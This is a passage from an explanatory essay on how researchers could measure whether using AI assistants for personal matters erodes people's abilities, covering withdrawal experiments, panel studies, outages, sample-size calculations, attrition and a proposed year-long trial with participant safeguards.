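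Randomly assigning people to different assistant styles makes sense when most of them would use an assistant anyway. People will also accept an assigned assistant for a while, since 89% of participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long daily study completed it. A year-long version could compare an assistant that writes Ruth's letters with one that makes her rehearse. But if both did equal damage, the study would find no difference, and readers could wrongly conclude that both were safe.

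Researchers can encourage people to use an assistant while leaving the choice to them. Suppose they offer a random half of participants a free subscription, and 60% of that half use an assistant for personal matters, compared with 35% of the others. If the encouraged half later scores 0.025 standard deviations (SD) lower on a test of ability, the researchers divide 0.025 by 0.25, the difference in use, and estimate that use lowers scores by 0.1 SD. The estimate applies only to people whose habits changed because of the offer. It also assumes that the offer affected scores only by changing use, which would be false if the money participants saved also affected their scores by improving their mood.

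### Paying people to stop

Economists have tested planned withdrawal from social media. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which some Facebook users were paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online, and more time socialising with family and friends and watching television alone. Their well-being improved, their political views became less polarised, and they knew less about the news. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two more large experiments of this kind.

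Because the Facebook users lost news knowledge, researchers should also measure what people lose when they stop using an assistant. If Ruth stops using hers, she may get more practice at quarrelling but worse information about her pension. The Facebook users also kept using the site less after the experiment ended. If former assistant users did the same, their continued low use could explain a lasting improvement in their unaided performance. Researchers would therefore have to keep recording use after people were free to return.

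Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied this method to 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. They randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device, but it could have missed someone using a different assistant on a phone.

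During the two weeks, the 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 SD and reported seeing more people in person. The implied confidence interval for the loneliness difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the effect may be tiny. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely (0.16 SD) and felt more competent (0.18 SD), but nobody tested their abilities.

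The study took only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most reliant. Participants earned an $80 bonus for abstaining for 14 days or $5.71 for abstaining for one day. This difference may be why 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. At the follow-up, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference.

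A withdrawal study that tested ability would also be hard to interpret if people did no better after two weeks without the assistant. They might have lost no skill, or they might have lost one that takes longer to come back.

### Following people without intervening

With a panel, researchers can follow people's ordinary use for years without asking anyone to change it. The simplest analysis compares heavy users with light users. If Ruth talks to her assistant for 20 hours a month and is lonelier than a colleague who uses it for two, the difference in loneliness may date from their schooldays. A within-person analysis instead checks whether Ruth feels lonelier after months in which she used the assistant more than she usually does. Because it compares Ruth with herself, anything about her that never changes can't affect the result.

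Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four countries four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* As mentioned earlier, people who increased their chatbot use later felt more isolated, but this finding is based on a single question. Increased use did not predict a significant decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, although feeling less connected did predict more use later. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

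Within-person analysis suits things that change quickly, such as mood, better than skills that fade over a year. Ruth's ability to settle a quarrel would hardly differ between a month of heavy use and the lighter month that followed. To detect a slow loss, researchers would have to relate her ability to her total use since the study began. But total use differs between people for the same reasons that made the simple comparison between people unreliable.

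Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart. People who stayed more engaged with the chatbots reported less time with others in person and lower well-being. However, only the second survey asked about time with others, so the chatbots may have displaced friends, or people with fewer friends may have stayed more engaged with the chatbots.

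What people use an assistant for also matters. In *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, asking questions and seeking advice were the uses most clearly linked to loneliness and, through it, to lower well-being. A panel study that recorded only hours of use could not have separated these uses from translation and programming.

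### Outages, bans and retired models

An outage cuts off all users at once, whether they are careful or reckless. *Beyond Code* (2025), a paper on software developers, explains that such a sudden loss of access reduces the bias that arises when people choose when to start or stop. It also describes a study of Italy's ban on ChatGPT that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' output over a short period, although less experienced users did better without it.

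ChatGPT outages are common but brief. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) counts 21 full outages during US stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024. SUFE's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes eight that lasted about two hours on average, and Singapore Management University (SMU) estimates that US share trading fell by roughly 10% during them. This drop is evidence that investors rely on ChatGPT, but an investor who waits two hours for it to return may still be able to work without it.

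Outages can also provide evidence against deskilling. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a call centre where workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got the assistant. They may have learned from it, but they had also gained experience in the meantime.

When a company retires a model, users lose it permanently but can usually switch to another. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, temporarily restored it for paying users after protests, and scheduled its removal from the API for February 2026. Someone who moved to GPT-5 still had an assistant to write letters, so the change could reveal attachment to a particular model but not how well the person could work without an assistant.

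To detect a loss during any of these events, researchers would need people's scores from before they began using the assistant, or at least from early on. A standing panel that took short unaided tests every few months would provide them. Researchers could then test the panel again within hours of an outage, and keep testing it if a ban lasted for weeks.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two equal groups, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

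*n* = 15.7/*d*²

*d* is the difference measured in standard deviations. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

A loss of 0.1 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. One person would hardly notice this loss, but it could matter across a population, or if it continued for ten years. To detect it, researchers would need 1,570 people per group (15.7/0.01).

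A baseline test reduces the required sample size, *n*, because it accounts for differences that existed from the start. If baseline and final scores correlate at *r*, researchers can multiply *n* by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, they need 51% as many people, or about 800 per group.

If the loss built up at a steady rate, only 4/52 of it, or 0.0077 SD, would be present after four weeks. The table shows how many people a four-week trial would need, and how faster early loss would help:

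| | Difference in SD | People per group | With a baseline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss after one year | 0.1 | 1,570 | 800 |
| Four weeks, steady loss | 0.0077 | 265,000 | 135,000 |
| Four weeks, loss slowing as in Ruth's worked example | 0.0139 | 81,000 | 41,000 |
| Four weeks, half of the year's loss already present | 0.05 | 6,300 | 3,200 |

Even with 1,000 people per group and a good baseline test, a four-week trial could reliably detect only losses of about 0.09 standard deviations or more. At a steady rate, a loss of that size would add up to more than one standard deviation in a year, so a null result is almost no evidence against slower losses. The trial would be much more useful if half of the year's loss appeared in the first month, but researchers would then have more reason to suspect that the loss was a temporary adjustment.

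The same formula helps in interpreting existing results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days and found no significant effect on loneliness or relationships. Without adjustment for baseline scores, groups of about 90 have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.4 SD. That is larger than any of the effects on preference or satisfaction described earlier.

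A study also needs more people when only some participants change their habits. In the encouragement example, the offer changed the habits of only a quarter of people, so the difference between the groups was a quarter of the effect of use. The study would need 16 times as many people, or about 12,800 per group even with a baseline test.

### What can go wrong over a year

Lonely or struggling people may use assistants more, in which case heavy users would do worse than others even if assistants had no effect. Randomly assigning people to use an assistant or go without removes this problem, but the people who need an assistant most may refuse to join a study that could take it away. When researchers can't assign people, they can measure loneliness, mood and ability at the start and adjust for them, but they can't adjust for traits they didn't measure.

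Use also changes in response to events during the study, such as the quarrels discussed earlier, and frequent surveys only partly solve this problem. Tossing a coin each day to decide whether a person has the assistant breaks the link between use and mood, but it measures only the effect of having the assistant that day. To find a slow loss, researchers would need to assign people to different amounts of use for months.

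Heavy users may drop out before a long study ends. Of the 1,182 people in Zhang and colleagues' first survey, only 439 returned for the follow-up, mainly because many had left the recruitment site. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in the intensity of chatbot use, and people with higher well-being were also less likely to return. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and uses it to adjust the results. This method works best with a variable that predicts who returns but has no direct link to the outcome. The number of tasks people had completed on the recruitment site strongly predicted who returned, but it may also be related to well-being.

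Dropout can hide harm when the worst-affected users are more likely to leave. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users lose 0.05 SD and the other 200 lose 0.30 SD, for an average loss of 0.10 SD. If half of those 200 leave, the average loss among the remaining users is 0.08 SD. Researchers should keep testing people who stop following their assigned arrangement and make an extra effort to find a random sample of those who disappear. They should also report the range of results they would get if the missing people had done much worse or much better than the rest. If too many people are missing, that range will be too wide to be useful.

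Companies may replace or retune a model during a long study. Zhang and colleagues could not see what Character.AI had changed between their two surveys. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. But after a year, a fixed model may be so outdated that participants secretly switch to a better one. Researchers could instead let the model change for both groups at the same time and record the dates. The comparison would stay fair, but the results would apply to a mixture of models.

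Few people will remain unexposed to AI assistants. Adults who have never used one are already unusual, and may differ from users in age, work or attitude. Zhao and colleagues argue that withdrawal experiments will become more necessary for this reason. Such experiments can show what people regain without the assistant, but not what they never learned. Even non-users have some exposure, because they may be answering letters that an AI wrote.

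### Loss, adjustment and distress

A removal test on the first day can't tell lost skill from annoyance or a shifted reference point, so researchers need to repeat it after weeks without the assistant. In these three invented results, each figure is how far former users trail a comparison group in SD:

| Day 2 | Week 4 | Week 12 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Temporary adjustment |
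| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Lost skill that people slowly relearned |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Lost skill that did not return, or that people had no occasion to practise |

The timing of the test matters because people practise during the wait. In the worked example, Ruth's capacity falls from 0.83 to 0.47 in a year, and four weeks of handling everything alone brings it back to 0.65. A test at that point would show only half of her loss, and one at eleven weeks would show almost none. Researchers who waited that long for her annoyance to pass could wrongly conclude that she had lost no capacity.

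Distress is a separate outcome, since people can depend on an assistant without having lost any capacity. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes how users reacted when GPT-4o was replaced. One wrote "I am in full grief mode today", and others spoke of trauma and betrayal. Nobody tested how these people handled their problems afterwards.

Distress can temporarily lower test scores, so researchers should record it at every test. If the scores recover as the distress fades, distress was probably the cause. If people feel fine by the fourth week but still reason or listen less well than the comparison group, distress is no longer a good explanation.

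### A feasible protocol

A pilot study would have to check the numbers in the plan proposed below. The main study would recruit adults who already use an assistant, since they are easy to find, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would have an assistant that drafts their messages, reassures them and recommends decisions. The second would have the same model, instructed to ask them questions and make them rehearse. The third would be paid not to use AI for quarrels, upsets and personal decisions. All three could use AI freely for recipes, spreadsheets and other impersonal tasks.

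| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Four weeks before the start | Everyone keeps AI out of personal matters and takes each test twice; the second result is the baseline |
| Months 1 to 12 | Each group follows its assigned arrangement and answers a short monthly survey |
| End of month 12 | Everyone gives up AI for personal matters |
| Two days later | First removal test |
| Four weeks later | Second removal test, which provides the main result |
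| Twelve weeks later | Third removal test for a random half; everyone is then free to use any assistant |
| Month 24 | Final test without AI, and a survey of current use |

The main outcome would be the quality of people's written reasoning about an unfamiliar dilemma, and participants would earn a bonus for reasoning well. Written answers are cheap to collect from thousands of people, and coders can score them without knowing who was in which group. Naming one main outcome in advance would stop the researchers from choosing whichever of a dozen measures happened to fall. A random tenth of each group would skip the earlier tests so that the researchers could detect practice effects.

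Everyone would also report how long upsets lasted during the four weeks before the start and the four weeks after withdrawal, when nobody would have AI help. The researchers would measure willingness and preference separately, along with benefits such as better decisions and shorter quarrels. Only a random subgroup would have face-to-face disagreements with a trained actor, because these are expensive.

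The most important comparison is between the first and third groups at the second removal test. To detect a remaining difference of 0.1 SD, the study needs 800 people per group. If lapses shrink the difference by a fifth and 30% of people drop out, the study needs about 1,800 per group, or 5,400 in total. With 450 people per group, the actor test could detect 0.2 SD under the same assumptions.

At Zhao and colleagues' rate of $40 a week, paying 1,800 people to give up AI assistants for a year would cost about $3.7 million. Paying them to give up only personal use should cost less, because relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations Zhao and colleagues collected.

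Taking away an AI assistant can harm users, so a study that does this needs rules for when to restore access. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) warns that forced separation can cause severe distress and that researchers who interrupt access must plan for it. In the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten heavy users in South Korea gave up language models at work, and the researchers told them beforehand that they could quit the study at any time.

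The same should apply here, and people who go back to the assistant should keep their pay for taking the tests so that they have no reason to hide their distress. The study should not enrol anyone who depends on an assistant in a crisis or because of a disability. If a participant reported suicidal thoughts, a clinician would call the same day and the restriction would end. The same would happen if two consecutive surveys showed a large rise in depression.

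An independent board would compare the groups at six months and could end any arrangement that was clearly harming people. It should require very strong evidence, such as a *p*-value below 0.001, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. The six-month check would cover well-being and include a small test, taken without AI help, for a random fifth of each group. Anyone whose arrangement ended early would still take the later tests.

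### Who could run it

A university could run this study with an open-weight model, as Kirk and colleagues did. Developers have far more users and can assign different versions of an assistant to hundreds of thousands of people. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and MIT researchers used software to classify over 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and surveyed more than 4,000 people.

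A company's usage logs record how often people ask the assistant for help, when and about what, but not what they can do without it. If a user stops writing to the assistant, the company can't tell whether she has learned to manage alone, moved to a competitor or turned to a friend. To find out what she can do alone, it would have to invite her to take a test, and users who accepted might differ from those who didn't.

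Companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Outside researchers would need to know which version of the assistant each participant used and when it changed, and be free to publish whatever they found. They may not need the text of the conversations. Participants can share usage data themselves, as 326 people did in Zhao and colleagues' study, and software can replace each conversation with a category label before researchers see the data.

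Personal conversations are harder to keep private than most usage data because they involve other people. Ruth may agree to share her chats, but her sister, whose messages appear in them, never agreed to let researchers read them. Deleting names may not be enough to hide who is involved in a well-known family quarrel. The safest approach is to collect only counts and categories, store them separately from the test results, and link the two with a code that the company doesn't hold.

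A company that suspects one version of its product weakens people's abilities should not assign users to that version for a year without telling them, even though companies routinely compare versions without asking each user for consent. Once participants know the study's purpose, some will practise more than usual or expect to do badly. Researchers can reduce these effects, but not eliminate them, by giving all groups the same explanation and relying on tests rather than self-ratings.

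### Audits, laws and the objection to monitoring

Shi and colleagues propose that regulators require major AI platforms to conduct and publish independent audits. These would examine whether heavy use for emotional support correlates with less human interaction, more loneliness or less investment in relationships across the population. Publishing the audits would make bad results harder to hide. But correlations with heavy use have all the problems described above, and none of the proposed outcomes is a capacity. An audit would be much more informative if it included a randomly assigned comparison and a removal test.

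Existing requirements are less demanding. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI when they could reasonably be misled, and to protect vulnerable users. Shi and colleagues criticise the bill for focusing on isolated interactions and want it to clearly cover general-purpose assistants. OpenAI publishes emotional-reliance scores with new models, but these measure only the models' replies.

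Denton and colleagues point out that panels and diaries are hard to run on a large scale, and that their results usually arrive after developers have built the model. An audit of last year's assistant could still inform the design of the next one if the harm came from a lasting feature, such as doing the user's thinking, but it would be less useful if the harm came from a quirk the company had already removed.

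Some people will object to the monitoring itself. Ruth may not want a company or a regulator keeping track of whether she can handle her own family. She may also be content to have an assistant draft her letters permanently. Shi and colleagues also make proposals that would go further than audits. They want assistants to notify users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, and a limit on how much assistants remember between emotional conversations. The notification would require software to check everyone's conversations for signs of emotion, and the limit would apply even to people who found the memory helpful.

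This is a strong objection to monitoring every user, and users would also learn little from it. If two tests a year apart have a correlation of 0.7, an individual's score typically moves by about 0.8 SD for reasons unrelated to any average loss. A company that warned Ruth about a drop of 0.1 SD would be reacting to noise. A study of several thousand paid volunteers could detect an average loss of that size without monitoring Ruth, and she could read the results and decide what to do about her letters.
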